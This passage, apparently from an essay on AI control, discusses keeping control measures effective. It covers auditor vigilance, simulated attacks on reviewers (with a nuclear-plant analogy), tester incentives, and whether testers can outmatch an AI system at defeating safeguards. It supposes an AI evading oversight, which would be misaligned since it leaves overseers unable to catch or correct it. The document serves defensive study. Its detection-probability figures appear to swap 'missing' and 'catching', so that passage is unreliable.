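The early steps of the argument are enough to conclude that containment should not rest on care alone. Extra protection, such as a program that tests the connection, often takes little effort, so a modest chance of a serious leak can justify it. The possibility of a larger disaster matters when a laboratory considers measures that would greatly slow its research. Babcock and colleagues expected competition to rule out such measures, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind.

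### Testing the reviewers

Balesni and colleagues say that a case for safety based on control measures must assume that the measures stay effective over time. They warn that this may not hold because the environment may change, researchers may discover new weaknesses, and the people who audit the AI system's actions may become less vigilant, especially when the work is routine or nothing has happened for a long time. They propose using several layers of protection, keeping the way these work secret from the AI system, and regularly simulating attacks to keep auditors responsive and reveal any decline.

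Nuclear plants have done something similar for decades. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, mock attackers tested each operating American plant about once every eight years before the attacks of 2001, and about once every three years since. Bunn says these tests have been enormously valuable for finding weaknesses, although the guards know when one is taking place.

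Such infrequent tests can't track a person's attention. If a reviewer's failure rate has risen from 1 to 10 per cent, a single simulated attack has only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem. With 20 simulated attacks in a year, she would have an 88 per cent chance of missing at least one, compared with 18 per cent if her failure rate had stayed at 1 per cent. One miss should therefore lead to more tests rather than a reprimand.

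The testers also need the right incentives, because each flaw they find may delay a release. Balesni and colleagues suggest linking testers' pay to the flaws they discover, giving them no financial stake in the release, and including outsiders among them. Bunn likewise wants teams independent of the guards to design the exercises, since few guards will seriously consider that they might be shirking.

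Passing the tests is reassuring only if the testers are better than the AI system at defeating the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that they are, and doubt that testers will stay better than sufficiently capable systems. At present, testers can have an advantage because they can try again after a failure, while an AI system that fails will usually get caught, and because they may know security procedures that the system has never seen. A laboratory would have to reconsider these advantages with every new model.

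Simulated attacks that test reviewers are also a recurring safeguard, and a busy laboratory could let them lapse like any other. One remedy is a program that prevents an agent from starting unless the reviewers have faced a simulated attack in the past month.
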